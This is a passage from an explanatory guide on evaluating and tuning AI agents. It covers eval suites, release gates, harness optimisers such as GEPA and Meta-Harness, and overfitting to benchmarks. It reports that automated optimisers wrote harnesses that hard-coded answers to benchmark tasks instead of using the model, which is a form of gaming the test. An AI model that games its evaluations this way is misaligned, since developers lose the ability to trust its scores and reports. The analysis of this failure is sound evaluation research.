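Wang and colleagues make this precise in a theorem about two possible causes. Let λ be the probability of the first cause before anyone looks at the evidence. Let β₀ measure how similar the evidence would be under the two causes. It is 1 if every possible log is equally likely under both, and 0 if the log always reveals the cause. Formally, it is the sum of √(P₁(e) · P₂(e)) over all possible pieces of evidence e, where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of e under each cause. For someone who only rereads or reanalyses the log, the probability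 of choosing the wrong repair is at least

λ(1 − λ) · β₀²

If the two causes are equally likely and β₀ is 0.9, this minimum is 0.25 × 0.81, or about 20%. Rereading the log may correct a careless first reading, but it cannot go below the minimum, because the log contains no further information about the cause.

A new experiment can provide that information. Each check j has its own overlap, ρⱼ, which measures how similar its results would be under the two causes. After n checks, the best possible decision is wrong with a probability of at most

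½ · β₀ · ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρₙ

For the failed refund, the developers could replay the same call in a test copy of the payment system. Suppose the replay succeeds 90% of the time if the cause was a timeout, and never if the order number is wrong. The overlap is then √(0.9 × 0) + √(0.1 × 1), or about 0.32. The error is at most 14% after one replay, which is below the 20% minimum error for rereading, and at most 4.5% after a second, independent replay.

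The theorem does not establish how often real transcripts are this ambiguous. Nor does the 57.3% result, because a better reader might have found more of the faults in the same transcripts. The theorem also assumes that only one of the two causes is present, which is not true of the kettle refund if the field names and the missing check both contributed.

### Does better diagnosis lead to better agents?

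Wang and colleagues added VERSE to four existing optimisers. Each optimiser edited a coding agent's harness for six rounds, using 110 training tasks and 50 validation tasks. The researchers then tested the chosen harness on 108 unseen Python tasks and on 107 newer tasks in five programming languages, only 20 of them in Python. The full system also uses self-evolution, which lets the optimiser rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes between rounds. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three evaluations.

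| Existing optimiser | Python: alone | Python: with VERSE tools | Python: full VERSE | Newer: alone | Newer: with VERSE tools | Newer: full VERSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 39.2% | 34.6% | 42.3% | 28.7% | 28.4% | 37.7% |
| AHE | 34.0% | 38.0% | 35.2% | 26.2% | 35.5% | 30.2% |
| Self-Harness | 29.6% | 40.1% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 31.8% | 30.2% |
| HarnessX | 32.7% | 38.9% | 35.8% | 27.4% | 27.1% | 37.7% |

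The unedited harness solved 34.0% of the Python tasks and 27.4% of the newer ones. Full VERSE beat the existing optimiser in every comparison on both test sets. This is encouraging, but each setting had only one run of six rounds, and the researchers found elsewhere that repeated runs of one method can differ by several points. The best Python result beat the best existing optimiser by 3.1 points, or about three tasks. The nine-point gain over Meta-Harness on the newer tasks is more convincing.

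The table also shows that an ablation on one system can mislead. On the Python tasks, removing self-evolution lowered the score with Meta-Harness by almost eight points but raised it with the other three optimisers. Removing the tools that test diagnoses and repairs also had inconsistent effects, lowering AHE's score by only 0.3 points in the main experiment but by about two points with smaller models. In the main experiment, the optimiser's drafts failed all of the first nine checks and it stopped using the tools after the second round, so the ablation removed tools that it had largely abandoned.

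Even with these tools, only about one in ten of the training tasks that an optimiser expected to fix across 18 runs of the main experiments passed in the next round. The submitted edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, counting only changes that reappeared in a second run. A team that tests a repair only on the failed task would miss any tasks that the repair broke. Optimisers that could change their own methods learned to include already-passing tasks in their draft checks, and did so in 34 of 81 checks, compared with two of 89 for optimisers with fixed methods.

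The value of a component can also depend on the model. Wang and colleagues took a harness produced with VERSE, which included an editing tool, and used it with another model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. With the original harness, that model edited code through shell commands and often got the quotation marks wrong. With the new harness, it solved eight tasks that it had failed for this reason. On Terminal-Bench, where the agent did not send its edits through such commands, the researchers saw no comparable gain.

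## How do teams use eval suites to design an agent?

After the shop's developers diagnose a failure, they can compare how each possible repair scores on an eval suite to decide which one to keep. Teams also use eval suites for larger decisions, such as what the agent should do, which design or model to use, and whether to release a new version.

### Deciding what success means

Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and reach different conclusions about unusual cases, such as late returns. Writing a task with a pass criterion forces them to settle those cases before they build anything.

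Descript, which makes video-editing software, based its evals on three requirements for its editing agent: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. At first, people graded the results. Now LLM judges grade them using criteria from the product team, and people periodically check the judges. Descript runs one suite to measure quality and another to catch regressions.

Anthropic first developed its coding agent, Claude Code, using feedback from employees and outside users, and added evals later. The first evals covered narrow behaviours such as concise answers and file edits, and later ones covered over-engineering, where the agent builds more than the user needs. Narrow behaviours are a natural place to start because people can agree much more easily on whether an edit changed the right file than on whether a design is too elaborate. Anthropic credits these evals with finding problems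 and guiding improvements but does not publish their scores.

### Choosing between designs

Teams can use an eval suite to choose between prompts. Anthropic's web-search evals, for example, include questions that Claude should answer from memory as well as questions that need a search. Suppose one prompt makes the model search in 98% of the cases that need it and 40% of those that don't, while another makes it search in 90% and 8%. The first prompt would score higher on a test containing only questions that need a search. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, the first would score 79% and the second 91%. Anthropic had to revise both the prompts and the eval many times before it found a good balance. The shop has a similar problem, because its agent can be too ready to pay refunds or too ready to refuse them.

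Evals can also guide the choice of tools. Anthropic's browser agent can read a page's underlying code, which is fast but uses many tokens, or take screenshots, which is slower but uses fewer. Extracting text from the code works better for summarising a Wikipedia article, while screenshots work better for finding a laptop case on Amazon. The team wrote evals that checked whether the agent picked the right method for each task, and reports that the agent became faster and more accurate.

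The wording of a description matters because the model uses it to decide when to call a tool or load a skill, a package of instructions for one kind of work. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* presents a program that tests and rewrites skill descriptions. The program made the model better at loading five of six public skills at the right times. A team can also check whether an addition is worth having by running the same cases with and without it. Anthropic's *Test plugins with evals* describes a command that does this for plugins, which are add-ons for Claude Code.

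For larger choices, cost can matter more than the score. Suppose the shop's agent passes 42 of 50 tasks with a separate planner and 41 without one, but the planner raises the cost per conversation from $0.12 to $0.30. A one-task difference is far too small to show that the planner helps, while the cost difference is clear. The shop should choose the simpler design unless a larger test shows a real benefit.

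### Adopting a new model

Anthropic expects that when a stronger model appears, teams without evals will spend weeks testing it, while teams with evals can adjust their prompts and upgrade in days. Anthropic's *Evals for Taste* (2026) describes a suite for an agent that makes slides. It replays real users' projects and measures quality, cost, speed, errors and token use in under six hours per model change. Teams also benefit from capability tasks that no current model can pass. Anthropic sometimes builds features as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months, and running the suite on a new model shows which of those features now work.

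A team's choice of tasks can make this comparison unfair. Martin (2026), in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, warns against picking cases because the current model fails them. Suppose the shop's current model and a new one each fail 20% of requests, and one model's failures are unrelated to the other's. If the shop tests both only on requests that the current model always fails, the current model will score 0% and the new one about 80%, although they are equally good overall.

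Martin recommends choosing tasks that a person judged hard and can explain. He would still include known failures from live use, but warns that ordinary traffic may be too easy because users tend to try what they expect to work. To check the eval itself, he suggests seeing whether stronger models, and models given more time to think, score higher, as they normally should. If they don't, the cause may be ambiguous tasks or a faulty grader.

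### Blocking a release

A release gate is a rule that stops a change from going live if the agent's eval results are too poor. Anthropic recommends running a coding agent on 20 to 50 tasks from recent work, both on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's instructions, skills or automatic hooks. In its example, an insurer's instructions file forbids the agent to log the full text of requests and responses because they can contain personal data.

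While shortening the file, a developer removes that line, which seems safe because other rules already keep fields labelled as personal data out of the logs. The suite then gives the agent an old task, to add logging to a page that shows the status of insurance claims. The agent works in a copy of the code from before the task was first done, without the eval files, so it cannot read the checks in advance. It now logs the whole response, including an unlabelled text field with a customer's name and phone number. Four of the task's five checks pass, but the fifth finds the response in the log, and the gate blocks the developer's change until the developer restores the line.

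The example requires every task to pass, although Anthropic notes that a team may set a lower threshold. The strict rule can cause many false alarms when an agent's results vary from run to run. If the shop has 30 regression tasks and the agent passes each 98% of the time, it will pass all 30 in 55% of runs, so the gate would block almost half of harmless changes.

The shop could repeat each failed task and block the release only if the agent fails again, which would reduce false alarms to about 1%. However, if an edit lowered the success rate on one task to 50%, two failures in a row would catch the problem only 25% of the time. The shop could therefore allow a second attempt for most failures but immediately investigate any payment to the wrong account.

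### One round of hill-climbing

Hill-climbing combines these uses in a loop. Cline's *A practical guide to hill climbing* describes the simplest form, in which a team runs the agent on a fixed set of tasks, changes one thing, runs it again, and keeps the change only if the score rises. In this invented example, the shop has 60 development tasks and 40 regression tasks, and runs each task three times.

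1. **Baseline.** The agent passes 108 of 180 development trials (60%) and 119 of 120 regression trials.
2. **Transcript diagnosis.** The developers read the 72 failed development transcripts. In 27 of them, the agent asks for an order number and gives up when the customer doesn't have one. The "look up order" tool also accepts an email address, but its description doesn't mention this.
3. **One edit.** They add the missing information to the description and leave everything else alone, so that any change in the results has only one likely cause.
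4. **Rerun.** The agent now passes 126 development trials (70%). If its trial noise is like that of the uneven agent described earlier, that noise gives the difference a standard error of about 3.7 points. The ten-point gain is therefore probably not luck.
5. **Regression check.** The agent passes only 113 regression trials. All six new failures come from two tasks in which the customer has placed two orders. The agent finds both by email and refunds the more recent one without asking which the customer means.
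6. **Human review.** A refund specialist reads the edit and the transcripts whose results changed, and rejects this version. The next round starts with a description that also instructs the agent to ask when it finds several orders.

A combined score would have hidden the problem. The agent passed 227 of the 300 trials before the edit and 239 afterwards, so a team that kept any edit that raised the total would have accepted an agent that refunds the wrong order.

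### LangChain's results and the Better-Harness recipe

LangChain's *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* reports the company's own results from a similar process. The score of LangChain's coding agent on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, while the model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed the same. After each experiment, several agents analysed the transcripts in parallel, and another combined their findings into proposed edits. Human review of these proposals was optional.

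In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain told the agent to plan, build, test and fix. It also added code that intercepted the agent before it finished and reminded it to check its work against the task. LangChain also gave the agent a map of its files at the start, warnings about time limits, and a suggestion to try a new approach when it kept editing the same file.

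LangChain also tested how much the model should reason. The agent scored 53.9% when it used the highest reasoning setting throughout, because it often ran out of time, and 63.6% with the next setting down. The company then used the highest setting for planning and checking and the lower one for the work in between, and the final harness scored 66.5%.

The total gain of 13.7 points equals about 12 tasks. If each score came from one run, Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about five points, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the gain. The last step, from 63.6% to 66.5%, is a gain of fewer than three tasks and could easily be luck. Some of the edits also suit the benchmark better than ordinary work. For example, LangChain acknowledges that real programming rarely has strict time limits. Because the developers used the same tasks for editing and scoring, the result doesn't show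 how well the agent would do on other tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% with an earlier version of this harness. LangChain says the score was lower because it had not repeated the tuning for Claude. If this is right, a team that tests a new model in a harness designed for the old one will underestimate the new model. The team should allow a promising model a few rounds of harness edits before rejecting it.

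LangChain later laid out the process as a set of steps. In *Better Harness*, Trivedy (2026) argues that evals are training data for agents, because each eval case gives a signal for the next edit. However, an edit can respond to a single transcript, whereas ordinary training usually combines many examples.

The recipe follows nearly the same steps as the shop's round, with some additions. The developers label every task by the behaviour it tests, such as choosing a tool. They divide each category into an optimisation set to guide edits and a holdout set to check whether those edits generalise. When an edit raises the total score but breaks some tasks, the optimising agent receives those failures and tries to fix them without losing the gain. Finally, a person looks for instructions that fit only the optimisation tasks, since these waste tokens on every run even when they do no harm.

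Trivedy tried the recipe with the models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 on a small sample of LangChain's evals. One new instruction was "Do not ask for details the user already supplied", and the agents then stopped asking redundant questions about schedules. Another was to "use reasonable defaults" when a request clearly implied them. The holdout tasks covered tool selection and the quality of follow-up questions, so they are weak evidence about other behaviours. The second instruction could be dangerous for the refund agent, which must not assume that a customer has agreed to a payment.

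### Automated optimisers

An optimiser can run the whole loop without a person. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present one that improves the prompts of an AI system and leaves the model unchanged. GEPA stands for Genetic-Pareto, and its algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the available tasks into a feedback set and a selection set. Score the original prompts on every selection task and put them in a pool of candidates.
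2. Pick a candidate from the pool to improve, favouring candidates with the best score on many individual tasks.
3. Run that candidate on a small batch of feedback tasks. Save the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
4. Show this material to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts.
5. Run the new version on the same batch. If the average score has not improved, discard it.
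6. If the score has improved, test the new version on every selection task and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

Step 2 distinguishes GEPA from simple hill-climbing. Suppose that, of five selection tasks, prompt A passes tasks 1 to 4, prompt B passes 1 and 5, and prompt C passes 1 and 2. GEPA will not choose C as a starting point, because A passes everything that C does and more. A is among the best on four tasks and B on two, so GEPA picks A two thirds of the time and B one third. Simple hill-climbing would always continue from A and might never use whatever lets B pass task 5. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which builds on the method, notes that prompts like C stay in the pool even though GEPA does not start from them.

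GEPA can turn a very short prompt into a detailed one. For one step of a question-answering system, the original prompt only named the inputs and the output. GEPA added examples and instructions for finding documents that the first search had missed. Across six tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat GRPO, a method that trains the model's weights, by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer trials. The tasks included mathematics, fact checking and following instructions, which are quite different from a long refund conversation.

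*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimiser more freedom. The optimiser is a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, that proposes new harness code. It can search a folder with the code, scores and transcripts of every earlier version, and it chooses what to read and which version to build on. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds.

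The proposing agent designed better harnesses when it could read full transcripts. On a text-classification problem, the median harness scored 34.6% when the agent had only earlier code and scores, 34.9% when it also had summaries, and 50.0% when it had the full transcripts. These scores come from the tasks used during the search. On separate test tasks, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best human design. This supports the human practice of reading transcripts, although the experiment compared the three kinds of access on only one type of problem.

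One search also shows why developers should change one thing at a time. In early rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent produced two candidates that combined structural repairs to the harness with prompt changes, and both scored worse. It identified the shared prompt changes as the likely cause and tested the structural repairs separately. After further setbacks, it switched to a safer change that only added to the harness, and this became the best candidate of the run.

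The final harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a human-designed harness that was one of the starting points for the search. The difference is about one and a half of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues used the same tasks for the search and the final score, arguing that the benchmark was too small and expensive to divide. They checked the code for text copied from the tasks, but this cannot detect every way a harness might overfit to them.

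The two methods overlap more than their descriptions suggest. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) applied GEPA to entire harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and one winning version included changes to how the agent ran shell commands. The paper also found that optimisers can reach similar final gains by different processes, so it is hard to tell from a final score alone which part of an optimiser works.

### Evals written by AI

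Language models can also write the evals. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 agents from 14 fields, including travel, medicine and network management. For each agent, the study included one general request for an evaluation and one specific request, such as checking whether the agent extracted medical terms correctly.

Coding assistants without special guidance wrote poor evaluations. They produced more than 12 measures per agent on average, and favoured response times and token counts over whether the agent had done its job. Their code was two to three times longer than necessary. They planned sensible criteria but then wrote code that only counted keywords. For the shop, such a grader might pass any conversation containing the word "refund".

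Zhou and colleagues then built EvalAgent, which gives a coding assistant instructions, templates and current documentation for writing evals. The generated code ran and produced a meaningful result at the first attempt in 65% of cases, compared with 17.5% for a baseline. The rate fell to 30% when the researchers removed the added guidance. Three experts preferred EvalAgent's evals in 79.5% of comparisons.

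The guidance clearly helps, but more than a third of the evals still failed at the first attempt. Success on this measure does not mean that the verdicts were correct. An eval that marked every polite refusal as a failure could still run without errors and produce varied scores. The shop would still need to compare an AI-written grader's verdicts with its specialists' labels.

Companies now sell or distribute tools that help teams with evals. *Towards Automating Eval Engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) introduces a LangChain skill that reads an agent's code and transcripts, proposes abilities to test, and prompts the user to approve each eval. In September 2026, Anthropic released two Claude Code commands for writing and using evals.

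The first command, build-eval, interviews the developer and looks for test inputs in a fixed order: live transcripts, then bug reports and support tickets, then five to ten handwritten cases, and finally cases generated from the code. It shows the inputs to the developer for approval and chooses the cheapest suitable grader. If it needs an LLM judge, the judge should be a different model from the one under test. The second, hillclimb, edits the application one change at a time and uses a held-out set to detect overfitting.

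Husain (2026), in *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, tested the commands with a colleague on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. He had three main criticisms:

- Claude asked them to choose a failure to test before they had read any conversations, so they could not tell whether its recommendation mattered.
- It asked them to check labels in long text files and report corrections in a separate chat. Later it asked whether they agreed with its grading but showed only total counts.
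- Its grader for call transfers combined four different failures, some of which needed a judge and some of which code could check.

Husain was still impressed by the problems Claude found without help, and considered this the strongest result he had seen from a tool of this kind. He decided not to use the tool yet, but its author promised changes. One trial on one assistant cannot show how well the commands work in general, and Husain has published competing eval skills. His second criticism is still persuasive, because people cannot meaningfully approve a label without seeing the conversation behind it.

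### Should teams write evals first?

Husain's first criticism reflects a wider disagreement. Anthropic's guide recommends eval-driven development, in which a team writes evals for a planned ability before the agent has it and then improves the agent until it passes. This resembles test-driven development in ordinary software. According to Anthropic, a team that writes evals at the start can easily turn product requirements into tasks, while a team that waits has to work out the success criteria from a system already in use.

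In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no". They argue that a language model can fail in too many ways for a team to predict which failures will matter, so a team that writes graders in advance will waste effort measuring imagined failures. They recommend reading real outputs first and writing graders for the errors found there. They make an exception for rules whose meaning is clear in advance, such as never mentioning competitors.

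Both sides rely mainly on experience. Anthropic cites its own products and its customers but does not compare teams that wrote evals early with similar teams that waited. One of its examples shows that a late start can work. Bolt, which makes an agent for building apps, already had many users when it began working on evals, and built an eval system in three months.

Husain and Shankar base their answers on their consulting projects and on teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, and they warn that these answers are opinions and "not universal truths". In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Willison quotes Husain as saying that they spent 60–80% of development time on their projects on error analysis and evaluation. This shows how much they value the work, but not that their approach produces better agents than doing the work in another order would.

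The EvalGen study, led by Shankar, provides some experimental support for reading outputs before writing criteria, because its nine developers changed their criteria as they graded outputs. Criteria written before any outputs exist will probably need revision too. The study did not test whether writing an early version wastes time or helps people notice what they had overlooked.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Anthropic also recommends collecting real failures and reading transcripts, and its build-eval command looks for live transcripts first. The positions differ mainly on what to do before such material exists. The exception that Husain and Shankar allow covers several of the refund agent's requirements. The shop already knows that the agent must identify the customer, respect the 30-day limit and get a "yes" before it pays, so it can write tasks to test these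 requirements before building anything. It can't predict which explanations will confuse customers or which tool replies will mislead the model, so it should wait for real conversations before writing graders for those problems.

### Removing stale tasks

An eval suite grows with every new failure, and some of its tasks stop being useful. Trivedy recommends regularly removing tasks that newer models always pass or that test behaviour the team no longer wants. LangChain also keeps a smaller group of tasks that the agent should always pass, and treats a sudden failure in that group as suspicious.

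The shop should immediately correct or delete any task that a policy change has made wrong. A task that the agent always passes is still correct and usually belongs in the regression set. If that set becomes too expensive to run, the shop can delete near-duplicates and run the easiest tasks only before a release or a change of model.

Removing tasks also changes the score. Suppose the agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and the shop removes 30 that it always passes. Its score falls from 80% to 71% (50 of 70), although the agent has not changed. To compare a new version with an old one, the developers need to recalculate the old version's score on the remaining 70 tasks. They can do this from the stored results without running the old version again.

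## Does repeated tuning overfit the eval set?

The shop's developers reuse the same 60 development tasks in every round of hill-climbing. After enough rounds, the score on those tasks will overstate how well the agent handles other requests, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. This can happen because an edit contains information that helps only with particular tasks, or because a version wins a comparison through a lucky run. Both occurred in experiments published in 2026, but how much of the measured improvement remained on new tasks varied between experiments.

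### Edits that encode particular tasks

A harness consists of text and code, so it can store answers. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cooling a tomato and putting it on a table. An optimiser edited the harness of a very small model until the agent solved every task used in the search. By then the harness had grown from 66 lines of code to 503, and it never called the language model. It contained a list of 47 objects with their likely locations, and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning.

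To find out how common this is, Ding and colleagues compared each tuned harness with two other versions. One was the original harness with as much computing per task as the tuned one used, for example ten attempts and a majority vote. The other was the tuned harness with all detected shortcuts disabled. They attributed the loss from disabling shortcuts to overfitting, and the original harness's gain from extra computing to computing alone. The remainder of the tuned harness's gain set an upper limit on its general improvement.

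Twenty-one of 25 combinations of optimiser, benchmark and model showed a statistically significant gain on the search tasks. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of that gain and extra computing for 14%. The shares varied widely. Shortcuts explained nearly all of the gain on ALFWorld and most of it on a mathematics benchmark where the same answer option was often correct, but very little of it on the software problems in SWE-bench.

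These percentages depend on what an analysing agent and a human reviewer recognised as a shortcut. In two of the SWE-bench combinations, they found no shortcut and no effect of extra computing, yet the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Held-out tasks also can't reveal a shortcut that works on them too. Only one of the five ALFWorld harnesses tuned by the same optimiser did worse than its original on held-out tasks, probably because those tasks follow the same templates as the tuning tasks.

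The refund agent's developers will rarely write anything so blatant, and some specific rules are sound. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, suggests asking whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. The 30-day refund limit passes because it comes from the shop's policy. A rule to request a photo for refunds above $60 fails if a developer chose $60 only because three failed tasks happened to exceed that amount.

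### Luck in selection

The second kind of overfitting can happen without any bad edits. Suppose the developers write 20 versions of the prompt that all have the same chance of success, p, on any given task. They run each version once on 50 tasks. If the variance within a task, p(1 − p), averages 0.12, the standard error of each score is √(0.12/50), or 4.9 percentage points.

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version will therefore look about 9 points (1.87 × 4.9) better than it is. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

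| Tasks | Trials per task | Best of 4 versions | Best of 20 | Best of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 5.0 points | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| 50 | 5 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |

Repeated trials help here because the example contains only trial noise. In practice, a version may also win because it happens to suit these 50 tasks, and repeating the trials does not correct for that.

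Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the highest score is still sensible. Suppose the true success rates of the 20 versions have a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4.9²), or 5.7 points, and the highest is about 10.7 points above average. Only 3²/(3² + 4.9²), or 27%, of the variance in scores comes from real differences in quality, so the winner's true success rate is only about 2.9 points above average.

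Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this kind of model on systems that rewrite their own instructions. They scored the new versions on the items used for selection and on 600 held-out items. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% of new versions improved on the current one, depending on the setting, so there were many chances for a worse version to be promoted by luck. In a preregistered study, systems that used 16 items to choose between versions finished with a score on those items 13–20 points above their held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1–5 points.

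Larger selection sets made the scores more accurate, but they did not always produce better systems. Held-out gains grew with set size on a question-classification task but not on school mathematics problems. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher. These were short tasks with one answer each, so the exact figures may not apply to agents.

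Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, found the same effect with agents. Three optimisers rewrote a skill, and each kept the edits that raised the success rate on a set of at most 30 tasks. With one of the two models, the reported gains were 3 to 17 points for SkillOpt and GEPA. The researchers simulated the same selection procedure with candidates identical to the original skill, and these matched or exceeded the reported gains in 56–94% of simulations. On separate test tasks, the 16 learned skills from both models were on average only 0.1 points better than the original, and they used about 16% more input tokens.

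The shop can run this check with little extra work if it has several trials of the unedited agent on each task. It can use those trials to simulate 20 "new versions" that are really the old one and see how large an improvement the best of them appears to make. If a real edit improves the score by no more than that, the gain is not yet evidence of progress.

### What happens when a team reuses held-out tasks

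Separate validation tasks keep developers from copying answers out of transcripts, but the validation scores still influence the developers' next changes. The earlier bound for the best of k classifiers applies only if all k were chosen before anyone saw a result. When each result influences the next edit, the final version could be any of many more than k possible versions.

Suppose a team tests 20 versions in turn on 1,000 examples and learns each time only whether the new version won. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of results, and each could lead to a different final version. Replacing 20 with 2²⁰ in the formula raises the margin from 5.8 points to 9.4. If the team sees the exact number of correct answers, each test has 1,001 possible results and the margin grows to about 27 points. With only 50 tasks, the margin is 42 points even if the team learns only whether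 each version won, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

Two methods from 2015 limit how much each test reveals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues presented a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. It compares the score on the training data with the score on the held-out data.
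2. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the analyst already knows.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst who never overfits can thus ask many questions, while one who overfits repeatedly uses up the budget.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't build on small lucky gains. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the proof for this rule depends on how short a description of the feedback history can be, which is also why yes-or-no answers did better than exact totals in the example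 above.

Both methods need far more data than most agent teams have. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows roughly with M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts a participant controls and ε is the tolerated error. Halving the tolerated error therefore takes about eight times as many examples. A team with 50 validation tasks can still apply the idea by showing developers only whether a version won by a clear margin.

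These bounds describe the worst case, and reusing test sets did much less harm in image classification. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. However, the models stayed in nearly the same order, and those that had improved most on the old images also improved most on the new ones. With heavy overfitting, the newest models would have lost the most accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final scores in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

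Overfitting is probably a bigger problem for agents than for image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and the ImageNet one 50,000, while an agent's eval set may have 50 tasks. Image researchers trained their models on separate data and mostly saw only an overall test score. Agent developers often read full transcripts of the tasks they later use for scoring, and their scores also vary by chance from trial to trial.

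### Gains on unseen tasks in 2026

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for editing the harness, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. An optimiser started from a minimal harness with one command-line tool and made several rounds of edits for each of three models. On the unseen test tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose 1.2 points, GPT-5.4's did not change and GPT-5.4 mini's fell 1.4. The three models' average score was 63.2% both before and after the edits.

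The researchers interpret this as severe overfitting, but their other results suggest the simpler explanation that the edits helped little even on the tasks used to make them. When they edited and tested on the same tasks, the average success rate of a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The test was also too small to rule out a modest improvement, since each of the 34 tasks is worth almost three percentage points.

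Their comparison with equal computing budgets is stronger evidence against the optimiser. Without access to test results, the original agent raised its average from 68.2% to 72.3% by making five attempts and picking the answer it judged best, while five rounds of harness edits lowered the average to 67.4%.

The same optimisation idea worked much better in long games. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, where agents have to work out unfamiliar rules, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could edit its harness while playing. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents adapted to each game separately and received detailed feedback from it, so the results show that they can adapt usefully to a task, but not that the improvement carries over to unseen tasks.

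*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tests optimisers under strict limits on what they can see. An optimiser can see inputs, results and transcripts for development tasks, but only total scores for validation tasks. It sees nothing from the test tasks, which the system runs after the optimiser has submitted its final harness. The study covered four benchmarks and 180 runs.

In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score from the search. Without bias, this should happen in about half the runs. Ursekar and colleagues do not attribute this to overfitting, because the test tasks may have been harder than the validation tasks. A team can tell the two explanations apart by running its unedited agent on both sets. If that agent scores the same on each, the test tasks are probably not harder.

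Although the validation scores were optimistic, the optimisers still improved on average on their starting harnesses in the test tasks. But on three of the four benchmarks, every final harness lost some of its gain when the researchers replaced the model inside the agent.

In *Beyond Prompts*, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) at Airbnb found larger gains for customer-service agents. They divided tasks into a repair set for finding and testing edits, a gate set for deciding whether to accept them, and a scorecard used once at the end. On the retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench, each run had a scorecard of 74 tasks, and the four retail repair sets contained 20 different tasks each. This imitates a company that receives a new batch of failures every week.

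The PRISM optimiser sorts failures by cause, then edits either the prompt or the code that checks tool calls. It raised scorecard results by 14.2 points on BFCL (a test of function calls), 14.9 on retail and 10.1 on telecom. The retail and telecom results measure how often all four trials of a task succeed, and the agent started very low on both, at 18.2% for retail and 6.1% for telecom.

Other optimisers did worse with the same splits. A version of LangChain's Better-Harness recipe gained 23.0 points in its best retail run but lost 13.5 with its worst batch. GEPA, which edited only prompts, lost 4.7 points on average. Testing on data hidden from the optimiser therefore reveals bad edits but does not prevent them.

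Because results varied so much between runs, Zhao and colleagues also report a "reliable lift", which estimates the gain an unlucky company would get if it ran the optimiser several times and released the harness with the best gate score. They simulated this 5,000 times by drawing runs at random from those they had, picking the one with the best gate score and recording its gain on the scorecard. The reliable lift is the 5th percentile of those gains. On retail it was 10.1 points for PRISM and −1.2 for the Better-Harness version.

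This measure is useful because a company releases one harness, not an average. But the estimates rest on at most 16 runs per optimiser, and resampling them 5,000 times adds no new evidence. The researchers also excluded runs in which the final agent got stuck on more than half of the repair tasks. They assumed that the infrastructure had failed, but bad edits may have caused some of those agents to get stuck.

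Wahi's field report is encouraging but offers less evidence. An optimiser for a contract-editing agent used 81 cases for development, while another 19 were frozen and hidden. The success rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the development cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the agent gained only nine cases out of 81 and two out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case.

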